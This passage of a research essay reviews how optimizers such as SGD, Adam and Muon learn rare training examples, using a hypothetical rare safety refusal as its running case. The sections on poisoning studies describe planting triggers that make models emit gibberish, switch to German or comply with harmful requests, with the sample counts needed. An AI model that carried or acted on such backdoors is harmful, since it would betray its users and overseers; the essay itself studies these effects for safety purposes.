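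Transformers probably don't work this way. Their internal representations of different tokens tend to point in similar directions, and the lag on rare tokens appeared even when Kunstner and colleagues trained only a transformer's last layer. Because of this similarity between representations, training on other refusals helps the network learn the painkiller refusal, but training on thousands of ordinary questions about painkillers hinders it.

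### When the majority's solution is nearly right

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, asked how far a network trained only on the majority is from one trained on everything. They split the loss into a majority part $L_1$ and a minority part $L_0$. Let $\tau$ be an upper bound on the gradient and curvature of $L_0$, and $\delta$ a lower bound on the curvature of $L_1$ near its solutions. If $\tau$ is small enough, each majority-only solution has a partner for the full data, no further away than

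$$\frac{4\tau}{\delta}$$

As the minority shrinks, $\tau$ also shrinks and the two solutions move closer together. Outside small regions around the majority-only solutions, any small step down the full gradient also lowers the majority's loss.

To test this, they took the cars and trucks from CIFAR-10 and removed cars until only about 3% of the data were cars. They trained a ResNet-18 on the trucks alone, then continued on the full data. The parameters had to move by only 0.6% of their overall length, but this took about 469 passes through the data because the gradients between the two solutions were tiny.

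That figure describes a bad case, because training started from a solution that ignored cars. From a random start, the network reached 99% overall accuracy after 100 passes and 99% accuracy on cars after 140. In the ordinary case, then, learning cars took 40% more training, which is inconvenient but not severe. The delay is easy to miss, though, because anyone watching only overall accuracy would have stopped at 100 passes.

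Bachoc and colleagues also analyse a toy problem in which both groups share one parameter. The majority wants it to be 0, the minority wants it to be $c$, and the minority has relative weight $\delta$ (a different quantity from the curvature above). Training ends at

$$\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\,c$$

When the classes share a parameter and the minority has a weight $\delta$ of one in 10,000, training moves the parameter only 0.01% of the way to the value that best fits the minority. The time this takes barely depends on $\delta$. With a separate parameter for each class, the rare class is learned slowly but eventually in full. Longer training therefore helps a refusal with a clear cue, which is closer to the case with separate parameters, but not the screen-reader preference, which has no cue and is closer to the shared case.

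Even with separate cues, fitting the training data may not be enough. Bachoc and colleagues used XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees and does not train by SGD, to predict income from census data. The minority was high-income women, about 3% of the data. As trees were added, training accuracy on this group rose from 55% to 85%, but accuracy on new data from the group rose only from 53% to 60%, and nearly all of that gain came early.

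### Smaller batches help SGD

The two accounts predict opposite effects of batch size when the total amount of data is fixed. Cutting the batch size by a factor of 16 gives 16 times as many steps, which should help a rare class with a weak signal. It also makes the noise variance 16 times larger, which should hurt if noise is the problem.

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, made this comparison with a 160-million-parameter language model and 1.3 billion tokens of text. With batches of 1,024 sequences, SGD did worse than Adam on tokens of every frequency, and the gap was largest on rare tokens. With batches of 64, SGD came close to Adam overall, and the gap was no longer larger on rare tokens. So for SGD, any harm from the added noise was smaller than the benefit of the extra steps.

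Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, found the same shift from SGD to Adam as batches grew, across text, images, genomes and molecules. But they doubt that imbalance is the main reason Adam does better. On human DNA, where the five tokens are nearly equally frequent, SGD's final loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's. They also repeated an experiment by Kunstner and colleagues that trained a vision transformer on an imbalanced set of images. Using a newer network design and clipping large gradients shrank the gap between the optimizers by about 93%.

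Zhang and colleagues did not report results for rare classes separately in that experiment. But rare classes made up a large part of the dataset, so SGD could hardly have matched Adam so closely if it had failed to learn them. Slow learning of rare classes looks like a common problem with SGD that good design can reduce.

### Noise slows Adam on rare examples

Most language models are trained with Adam, which noise affects differently. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Without noise, the two are equal in size, so the parameter moves by the full learning rate at each step, however small its gradient. Noise increases the second average but not the first, which makes the steps smaller.

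Take a parameter that only the painkiller refusal affects, with $p = 1/10{,}000$ and batches of 256. Its average gradient is $p|g|$, while its root-mean-square gradient is

$$|g|\sqrt{p^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{B}} \approx 0.00063\,|g|$$

If the running averages cover many refusals, Adam moves this parameter at about 16% of full speed. The speed falls to 1.6% if ordinary messages also push the parameter in random directions, a tenth as hard as a refusal does.

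| Speed relative to a feature present in every example | Full-batch training | Batches of 256 | Batches of 256, plus noise from ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Adam | 100% | 16% | 1.6% |

In this calculation, noise suppresses learning from the rare example by reducing the boost that Adam would otherwise give it, rather than through the drift towards low noise that Wentworth described. Even in the last column, the refusal's relative speed under Adam is 160 times its relative speed under gradient descent.

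Srećković and colleagues derive a similar effect for sign descent, where the average movement per step is proportional to the square root of the batch size when noise dominates. Their experiments are consistent with this. With Adam, performance on common and rare tokens differed more at a batch size of 64 than at 1,024, the reverse of what happened with SGD. The runs with smaller batches also took more steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, but we would normally expect extra steps to help rare tokens.

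*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025), a theoretical study of a very simple language model, finds that sign descent handles a growing vocabulary better than gradient descent only if token frequencies fall no faster than under Zipf's law. If they fall faster, sign descent does worse.

### Rare words and rare situations

Adam's success with rare tokens may not carry over fully to rare refusals. Zhang and colleagues trained a small GPT model with SGD on most layers and Adam on the rest. Using Adam only for the output layer closed 69% of the gap between the two optimizers, and using it only for the input embeddings closed 33%. Both layers have a separate set of parameters for each token, much like the model with one parameter per class. But a refusal typically consists of common words. The situation that calls for it is rare, and no set of parameters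 belongs to that situation alone.

Evidence on groups without their own label is limited but encouraging. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) followed up on the work of Bachoc and colleagues in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*. They trained a network to distinguish lodgepole pine from all other forest types. Aspen, which made up 1.6% of the data, was labeled only as "other". Early in training, accuracy on aspen was 64% with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and 51% with SGD. The gap on the majority was smaller, at 91% to 88%.

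Faster learning does not necessarily mean a smaller relative delay. Bachoc and colleagues cut one CIFAR-10 class to 50 images and measured how much longer that class took than the whole dataset to reach an accuracy threshold.

| Network | Parameters | Extra training with SGD | Extra training with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 543,000 | 450% | 326% |
| VGG11 | 9 million | 291% | 401% |
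| ResNet18 | 11 million | 292% | 465% |
| ResNet50 | 25 million | 157% | 369% |
| ResNet101 | 42 million | 145% | 220% |

AdamW often reached the overall threshold sooner, but the rare class still lagged far behind. The learning-rate schedules differed, so I would not read much into the differences between the last two columns. The largest network had the shortest relative delay with either optimizer, but still needed more than twice as much training for the rare class.

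### Muon and rare facts

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. Any gradient matrix $G$ is a sum of separate patterns with strengths $s_i$, and Muon sets all the non-zero strengths to 1:

$$G = \sum_i s_i u_i v_i^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_i u_i v_i^\top$$

In practice, it does this to a running average of the gradient. A rare fact with its own pattern can then learn as fast as a common one, even if both use exactly the same parameters. Adam can't guarantee that, because it rescales each parameter separately.

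*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on synthetic biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. A 160-million-parameter model was trained to answer questions about these people. SGD, Adam and Muon all did well on questions about the people who appeared often. On questions about those who appeared rarely, SGD did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did substantially better still, with less variation between runs.

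This is a closer parallel to the painkiller refusal than rare tokens are, because the network has to link a cue, the person's name, to a particular answer. Most of Muon's benefit came from the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry information forward, which earlier research had identified as places where transformers store facts.

Wang and colleagues also analysed a one-layer memory whose facts have orthogonal representations. Suppose a fifth of the facts account for four-fifths of the data. One step of gradient descent large enough to make the best-learned fact nearly certain may leave the worst-learned little better than a guess among all the possible answers. With Muon, the memory learns all facts about equally well. Adam can produce either result, depending on whether the representations of different facts share coordinates.

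Copies of the same fact still reinforce one another, so orthogonality doesn't help gradient descent here the way it did in the exception Kunstner and colleagues described.

Other studies support the same conclusion. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) measured how sharply the loss curves along each optimizer's steps. Adding imbalance to the data raised this curvature from 1.63 to 2.38 for Adam, but only from 1.00 to 1.25 for Muon, where 1.00 is Muon's value before the imbalance was added. Sharp curvature limits the size of a safe step, and the same limit holds back gradient descent in the simple model. Lezane and colleagues found that the loss on the rarest 5% of tokens in WikiText-103 rose throughout training with SGD, but rose at first and then fell with AdamW and Muon.

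The theory behind Muon's advantage mostly leaves out sampling noise. Wang and colleagues use the exact average gradient in their proof, and Lezane and colleagues model training as a smooth, noise-free path. In a real batch, some weak patterns come from rare facts and others from sampling noise, and Muon amplifies both.

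## The case that models learn rare examples readily

Networks trained with SGD routinely fit examples that have nothing in common with the rest of their data. Feldman (2019) points out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that image classifiers usually reach 95% to 100% accuracy on their training set, even when they get only 50% to 80% of new images right. They can also exceed 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, after researchers replace every label with a random one. Nothing else in the data helps to predict a random label, so the network has to learn each photograph's label separately. These results would be impossible if gradient noise reliably stopped SGD from learning information found in only one example.

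Results from image classifiers don't rule out a delay in learning rare examples, because these classifiers typically see each photograph dozens of times, whereas language models see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times.

### Why it pays to memorize single examples

Feldman tried to explain why networks that memorize so much still do well on new data. He models each class as a mixture of subpopulations. In a class of bird images, a subpopulation might be one species photographed in foliage. In a long-tailed distribution, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a sizeable share of the data. A training set of $n$ examples will then contain many singletons, which are the only examples from their subpopulations.

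If the rest of the data don't reveal the label of a singleton (the only training example from its subpopulation), the network must memorize that label or risk getting the whole subpopulation wrong. If the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all data, memorizing the singleton improves accuracy on new data by roughly $1/n$. If the subpopulation is far rarer, the singleton appeared by chance and memorizing it gains almost nothing. The two kinds of singleton look the same in the training set, so a network must memorize both to benefit from the useful ones.

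Feldman proved that the expected error is at least

$$\text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of singletons not fitted}$$

where

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance of drawing a subpopulation exactly once is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that turned up once.

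If 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and failing to fit the singletons adds about 7 percentage points. This is also why methods that limit memorization, such as private training, tend to reduce accuracy most for rare groups.

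The theorem shows that a near-optimal network must memorize most singletons, but not that SGD will memorize any particular one. In the Zipf example, missing one singleton lowers accuracy by about 0.001 percentage points, and the effect is large only when added up over some 8,500 of them. A network that fitted all of them except the painkiller refusal would still be almost optimal, because the theorem gives every mistake equal weight.

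### Which images networks memorize

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, giving each network a random 70% of the data. This let them estimate memorization scores without retraining for each left-out example, which would have taken millions of runs. To score a training image, they compared how networks that had seen it and networks that hadn't performed on that image. Comparing the same two groups on a test image measured the training image's influence on it.

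About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6, so the memorized images contributed somewhat more to accuracy than average.

The CIFAR-100 results test the theory more directly. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the networks' accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 15 points. The pairs involved 888 test images, and 774 of these depended on just one training image. Removing the influential training images cut accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.14% to 45.38%. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and the 888 images accounted for nearly all of that drop.

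The pairs with an influence above 0.4 are less interesting, because the two images are almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the influences are weaker than that, and most of those are between images that look alike but aren't from the same series.

Most memorized images had no visible benefit. Of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images with memorization scores above 0.25, at most 6% strongly influenced any test image. The test set is only a fifth the size of the training set, so many useful images may have had no counterpart in it. Still, the review *SoK* (2023) also states that networks are likely to memorize everything in the tail, but that only some of it helps with new data.

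Others have questioned whether memorization is necessary. Arpit and colleagues showed in 2017 that regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, can make random labels harder to fit with little loss of accuracy on real data. Feldman and Zhang reply that those networks still memorized many random labels and fitted the real data almost perfectly. Li and colleagues object that the theory lumps atypical examples together with noisy ones, although only the atypical ones are worth memorizing. In support of memorization, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features.

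If these results carry over to language models, a model that memorizes one example of refusing a painkiller request should also do better on messages that closely resemble that request. The results give less reason to expect improvement on a message that hints at self-harm in quite different words.

### Small groups with large gradients

Rare examples' gradients are not always about as long as other examples', though the weak-signal account assumes they are. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full batches and tracked the images whose loss changed most at each step. These images came in opposed groups, such as planes against a blue sky and other things against a blue sky. Any step that strengthens the link between blue and "plane" lowers the loss on the first group and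 raises it on the second.

Early in training, the network finds a compromise between the two groups. It then becomes more sensitive to the blue background, so each step overshoots the compromise by more than the last, and the two groups' losses swing in opposite directions. The groups are so small that the average loss hardly moves until the swings are large enough to make it spike. After that, the network either relies less on the background or jumps to a different region of parameter space.

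The outliers had much larger gradients than randomly chosen images. Rosenfeld and Risteski saw similar swings with SGD at a batch size of 128, and they argue that larger batches may not help, because the conflict is between groups of examples, not a result of sampling.

So a small group can dominate training, but the network doesn't necessarily learn it well, since the loss on these groups kept returning to high values. The painkiller refusal is like these groups in that it looks much like messages that need the opposite response. But the opposing signals are equally strong in Rosenfeld and Risteski's theoretical model, whereas ordinary painkiller questions outnumber the refusals 9,999 to one.

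### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

Security research offers striking evidence that language models can learn from rare examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added documents to the training data that were designed to make models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on the standard amount of about 20 tokens per parameter and the rest on either half or twice that amount. Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 documents, and none learned it from 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

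The number of documents mattered more than their share of the data. In the standard run of the smallest model, 100 documents made up about 0.0014% of the tokens. That is almost nine times the share that was enough for the largest model, yet the smallest model failed to learn.

The fine-tuning results are even harder for the noise account to explain. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service with a batch size of 1, the noisiest setting possible. The planted behaviour was answering in German after the trigger. The success rate exceeded 80% with 50 to 90 planted examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the larger dataset, fewer than one in 1,000 examples were planted.

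With 1,000 total examples, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of planted examples needed from 90 to 20. In the invented case of the growing weight, a high learning rate drove the weight to zero. Here it made rare examples more effective, so that mechanism evidently did not dominate. It is hard to say why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result. They fitted a curve to these runs in which the number of planted examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. For an 80% success rate, the curve implies about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

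Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B, another open model, with planted examples making up 10%, 25% or 50% of certain batches. When the planted examples were packed more densely, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on the behaviour. This would make sense under Adam, which limits how far one batch can move the parameters, however many of its examples push them in the same direction. But even the sparsest of these batches held about 100 planted examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about batches that hold one or none.

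### When ordinary data help

Adding ordinary data can even help a model learn from rare examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and receives a name that went out of use after the 19th century. Earlier work had shown that training on such names can lead a model to adopt a 19th-century persona on unrelated topics. When trained on the 600 examples alone, the model showed the persona in at most 10% of its replies to Michael. After the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users receive modern bird names, that figure rose to 71.9%, and the persona rarely appeared in replies to other users.

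A second experiment used 5,000 examples meant to teach the model to answer Michael in German. Training on these examples alone had no effect, even when it continued for as many steps as in the largest mixture. With 100,000 ordinary examples added, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the planted examples, the task and the name always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them calls for the unusual behaviour. The task is the more prominent feature, and the model attributes the behaviour to that. Ordinary examples of the same task, without the name, correct the mistake. With $n_p$ planted and $n_c$ ordinary examples, the share of the behaviour that the model shows in response to the name alone is

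$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the ordinary examples match the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The values $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly the regression penalises attributing the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and closely matched data, 5,000 planted examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 ordinary examples raises this to 76%.

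The same logic could help with the painkiller refusal. If every training message about maximum doses led to a refusal, the network might learn to refuse all of them. Because the ordinary questions are answered, the network can learn to refuse only when there is a hint of self-harm. So the majority of examples can help a network learn a rare one as well as interfere with it.

Contrast can't make up for too few examples, though. If a fine-tuning set contained only two refusals, $L$ could not exceed 0.13% with these constants, however many ordinary questions the set also contained. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B learned nothing about answering in German from 400 planted examples among 100,000 ordinary ones, but began to learn at 500.

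### Fewer than one example per batch

Clarke and colleagues also provide evidence for the noise account. They kept 500 planted and 100,000 ordinary examples, varied only the batch size, and trained three models at each size. The last column shows the peak rate at which the most successful of the three answered Michael in German.

| Batch size | Average number of planted examples in a batch | Models that ever answered Michael in German | Peak rate of the best model |
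|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 | none of 3 | 0% |
| 32 | 0.16 | none of 3 | 0% |
| 64 | 0.32 | none of 3 | 0% |
| 128 | 0.64 | 1 of 3 | 30% |
| 256 | 1.27 | all 3 | 24% |

Learning failed completely in the runs with small batches, even though they took up to 16 times as many steps. The extra steps should have helped if a weak average gradient were the only problem. This fits the earlier calculation in which noise reduces the boost that Adam gives to rare features. The optimizer also mattered. In the same kind of experiment with another open model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the model learned the German behaviour with AdamW but never with plain SGD.

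However, a model can learn from planted examples even when batches contain fewer than one on average. With 1,500 planted examples among 400,000 ordinary ones, the average was only 0.48 per batch, and the model still learned. The experiments also used the same learning rate at every batch size, although smaller batches often need a lower one. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with a retuned rate.

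The signal in each example was also unusually faint. The planted examples were lists of numbers that contained no German, written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. Each example that Souly and colleagues planted for GPT-3.5 Turbo contained an answer in German, and that model learned at a batch size of 1. A refusal in a training set also shows the desired behaviour openly, so it is probably closer to Souly and colleagues' examples than to the lists of numbers.

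### A trigger is easier to learn than a refusal

A trigger phrase that appears almost nowhere else is an ideal cue. Ordinary text seldom activates the parts of the network that respond to it, so training on other data does little to weaken that response. A hint of self-harm is much harder to detect because people can express it in many ways, some of which resemble harmless messages about pain or a bad week.

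The design of the Llama experiment makes this difference more important. Souly and colleagues increased the number of harmless instructions from 1,000 to 100,000. The examples most similar to the planted ones were harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, and there were always exactly as many of these as planted examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data barely interfere with learning from rare examples, but it didn't test what happens when near-identical examples with the opposite answer outnumber the rare ones 9,999 to one.

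Clarke and colleagues came closer to that situation, with ordinary number lists outnumbering the planted ones by 267 to one in their most lopsided successful runs. But a name at the start of a message is still an unmistakable cue, and nobody has run the same test with a cue as vague as a hint.

The planted behaviours also faded with further training. When Souly and colleagues put all the planted examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of answering German questions in English were enough to cut the German behaviour to below 30%. In Pythia, further pretraining on clean data eroded the behaviour more slowly. A refusal learned from a small safety dataset could fade in the same way if later training contained nothing like it.

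### Share or count

Some studies find that a text's share of the training data affects how well models memorize it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. Models of the same size memorized an inserted text less well when trained on the larger corpus, even when the text appeared the same number of times.

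This seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, but the two designs differ. When Souly and colleagues pretrained models from scratch, the models with more data were mostly also larger, and larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have hidden the effect of dilution. At a fixed model size, they varied the amount of data only fourfold, and only for the two smallest models. They also tested whether models learned a trigger, which is one simple rule, while Wei and colleagues tested how well models retained specific texts. Forgetting probably adds to the difference. Wei and colleagues found that models can forget inserted text when they stop seeing it, and in a larger corpus the repetitions are further apart.

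Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report the sharpest thresholds in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed synthetic biographies of 320,000 people with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% of the data or less, and its accuracy began to improve steadily only above about 30%. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

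Neither gradient noise nor a lack of exposures easily explains a failure after 3,000 repetitions. Gu and colleagues attribute it to limited capacity. Suppose a model can store $M$ bits, and its loss on web text falls in proportion to $M^{-\alpha}$. One more bit spent on web text then lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. One bit spent on a fact that makes up a fraction $f$ of the data lowers the average loss by about $f$. The model does better to store the fact only if $f$ exceeds a threshold that scales as

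$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.283 from how loss on web text fell with model size, and they measured 1.152. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

They also tested the explanation by removing data. A model with 410 million parameters had learned almost nothing from a mixture that included 1.28 million biographies. When they kept a random 56% of the biographies and repeated those more often, accuracy rose to nearly 40%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was still too rare, and accuracy was almost zero.

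These thresholds seem less worrying for the painkiller refusal. When biographies of 320,000 people make up 30% of the tokens, each biography accounts for about one token in a million. A refusal with a share of one in 10,000 is roughly a hundred times more common. If it takes up no more capacity than a biography, even a very small model should have room for it. Capacity is more likely to be a problem when safe behaviour depends on hundreds of thousands of unrelated exceptions, each about as rare as one biography.

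## Experiments that separate noise from weak signal

The noise account and the weak-signal account predict different results if the noise shrinks while the average gradient stays the same. Full-batch runs have shown that rare classes can lag without any sampling noise, but noise might still make the lag worse. Training the same network with small and large batches is the obvious test, but it usually can't settle the question.

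### What a fair test needs

Suppose a fine-tuning set holds a million examples, 100 of them painkiller refusals, and two runs use batches of 256 and 4,096. In one pass through the data, the first run takes about 3,906 steps and the second about 244. At the same learning rate, the second run gets a sixteenth of the total push towards refusing, so it would do worse on refusals even if noise were harmless. Developers often compensate by raising the learning rate along with the batch size. But a 16-fold increase also makes the accumulated noise nearly the same in both runs.

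The table shows what changes when the batch size goes from 256 to 4,096, for plain SGD with a fixed gradient and independent draws.

| Comparison | Total average push | Accumulated noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes, same learning rate | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| Same number of passes, learning rate 16 times higher | same | same |
| Same number of steps, same learning rate | same | 1/16 |

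Only the last comparison isolates noise, but its large-batch run has to process 16 times as much data. The comparison also doesn't show which batch size is best in practice, since a less noisy run could usually use a higher learning rate.

A result can reverse depending on whether training progress is measured in steps or tokens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tracked when models form induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. With smaller batches, the heads formed after more steps but fewer tokens.

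Some losses also stop working when a batch contains no rare example. *A time-series classification framework for individual-level absenteeism prediction under severe class imbalance* (2026) reports that a network's ability to recognize absences collapsed at batch sizes below 64. This is weaker evidence for the noise account than it looks, because the loss included an estimate of accuracy on absences, which is undefined in a batch without any. At a batch size of 16, the average batch contained fewer than one absence.

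Controlling what goes into each batch can reduce noise with less compute. *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (2025) proposes stratified batches, each with roughly the same mix of examples as the whole dataset. This removes the randomness in how many rare examples each batch contains without changing the average gradient. But if only one in 10,000 examples is a refusal, a batch would need at least 10,000 examples to include one in that proportion.

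All this applies to plain SGD. With Adam, batch size changes the average step as well as the noise, so even the last row of the table mixes two effects.

### The minority initial drop

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, went furthest in separating the effects of noise and weak signal on rare classes. They started from what they call the minority initial drop, a pattern in which overall performance improves early in training while performance on the minority class gets worse, often falling below chance.

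The full-batch explanation needs only the gradients of the two classes. Let $g_{\min}$ and $g_{\text{maj}}$ be their contributions to the average gradient, $\alpha$ the angle between them, and $C = \|g_{\text{maj}}\|/\|g_{\min}\|$. A small step down the full gradient changes the minority's loss by about

$$-\eta\,\|g_{\min}\|^2\,(1 + C\cos\alpha)$$

so that loss falls only if $\cos\alpha > -1/C$. At the start of training, $C$ is roughly the imbalance ratio. With 60 majority examples for every minority example, the minority's loss rises as soon as the angle exceeds about 91 degrees. The classes hardly need to conflict at all. As the network fits the majority, $g_{\text{maj}}$ shrinks, $C$ falls, and the minority finally gets its turn.

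Francazi and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 30,000 images of animals and 500 of vehicles from CIFAR-10. They measured recall, the share of each class that the network identifies correctly. Under full-batch gradient descent, recall almost immediately rose to 100% for animals and fell to zero for vehicles.

They then divided each class's gradient by its own length before adding the two, a method they call per-class normalization. The change in the minority's loss becomes $-\eta\,\|g_{\min}\|(1+\cos\alpha)$, which is negative unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The drop disappeared, and the normalized run took about 122 steps to reach 70% average recall on new images, compared with about 2,200 for ordinary gradient descent. Neither run had sampling noise, so these results are straightforward evidence for the weak-signal account.

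### Equal lengths, noisier directions

With small batches, per-class normalization no longer prevented the drop. It made the two classes' gradients equal in length, but the minority gradient was computed from far fewer examples, so its direction was less reliable.

Suppose that within each class, a single example's gradient strays sideways from the class average by three times the average's length. A batch holds $n$ examples of the class, and the sideways parts partly cancel. After normalization, the part of the gradient that still points the right way has length

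$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9/n}}$$

This is 0.93 for 60 majority examples and 0.32 for one minority example. (The paper's formula approximates this for larger $n$.) If the sideways parts are unrelated to the other class, the minority's loss now falls on average only when the angle between the class gradients is below about 110 degrees. That limit is still much better than the 91 degrees without normalization, but the loss no longer falls at almost any angle.

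So in this algorithm, noise does suppress learning from the rare class. Normalization causes noise to weaken the signal, because unit-length vectors pointing in scattered directions have a short average. Plain SGD doesn't normalize, and its batch gradient is correct on average however noisy it is. The explanation for full-batch training is therefore enough to account for the drop under plain SGD.

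Francazi and colleagues tried several corrections, the most informative of which rescales the minority class's gradient until its useful part matches the majority's. With this correction, on a set of 5,000 trucks and 714 cars, minority recall rose steadily from the start instead of dropping first. Rescaling multiplies the noise by the same factor as the signal, so their ratio doesn't change. The missing average signal had therefore caused the drop, since restoring it was enough to prevent the drop without reducing the noise.

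The other corrections fill every batch with equal numbers from each class. These are the results for the animals and vehicles:

| Method | Steps to 70% average recall | Best average recall on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 2,200 | 73.3% |
| Full-batch, normalized per class | 122 | 87.6% |
| SGD | 1,540 | 81% |
| SGD, equal numbers per batch | 10.8 | 89.3% |
| SGD, equal numbers per batch, normalized per class | 5.4 | 94.2% |

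Balanced batches work very well, but they provide little evidence about the effect of noise, because they both make the minority's gradient less noisy and raise its weight in the average about 30-fold.

The first and third rows come closest to testing noise alone, and the noisy method did better in both. I would not rely on this result, because the learning rates differed and SGD ran for 80,000 steps, compared with 3,500 for full-batch training. In the three comparisons with a 7-to-1 imbalance, SGD took four to eight times as many steps as full-batch training to reach the same threshold.

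These results may not apply to refusals for two other reasons. The imbalance never exceeded 100 to 1. The normalized method also requires every batch to contain both classes, but if one in 10,000 examples is a refusal, a batch of 256 usually contains none.

### One pass through the data

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, asked whether noise changes what a network learns when it sees each example only once, as in much language-model pretraining. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, and GPT-2 Small on C4, a large collection of web text. They also trained a third network on ImageNet for ten passes, randomly changing the images to approximate fresh data. They compared runs by the number of gradient steps, as in the last row of the first table.

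When the networks made many passes over a small dataset, large batches did better at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower test loss. With fresh data, the larger batch was better at every step.

Gradient noise might lead training to a worse solution, or it might only slow training along the same path, which Vyas and colleagues call the "golden path". To test this, they trained GPT-2 with a batch size of 64 and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through. The loss dropped sharply and then followed, with a delay, the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start. When they switched from 512 to 64, the loss jumped and then followed the curve of the noisier, small-batch run.

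Models with equal losses can still behave differently, so they also compared predictions. They measured the total variation distance between two models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities, and averaged it over test data. Shortly after the switch, the formerly noisy model differed from a low-noise model about as much as two low-noise models with different random starts differed from each other.

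This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the noise account, in which SGD drifts into low-noise regions and stays there. It fits the experiment by Arditi and colleagues, where noise moved the weights without changing the function they computed. Vyas and colleagues also do not claim that the weights themselves follow the same path.

They also prove that, for a quadratic loss, noisy and noiseless runs have the same average parameters at every step. This proof is not a good argument against the noise account, because it assumes that the noise has the same size everywhere, and Wentworth's drift occurs only where the size varies.

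### Could the average hide a rare group?

The average total variation distance could easily hide a failure to learn a single rare behaviour. If noise completely changed a model's predictions on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by at most 0.0001, and two runs with different random starts differ by far more than that. We therefore couldn't tell from these experiments whether GPT-2 had failed to learn one particular kind of refusal.

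Damage to *all* rare data would be much easier to see in the average loss. If noise permanently raised the loss on the rarest tenth of tokens by half a nat, the average loss would rise by 0.05 nats, and the curves would probably not line up so well after the switch. The results are therefore evidence against a general, lasting effect on rare data, but they don't rule out an effect on some particular part of it.

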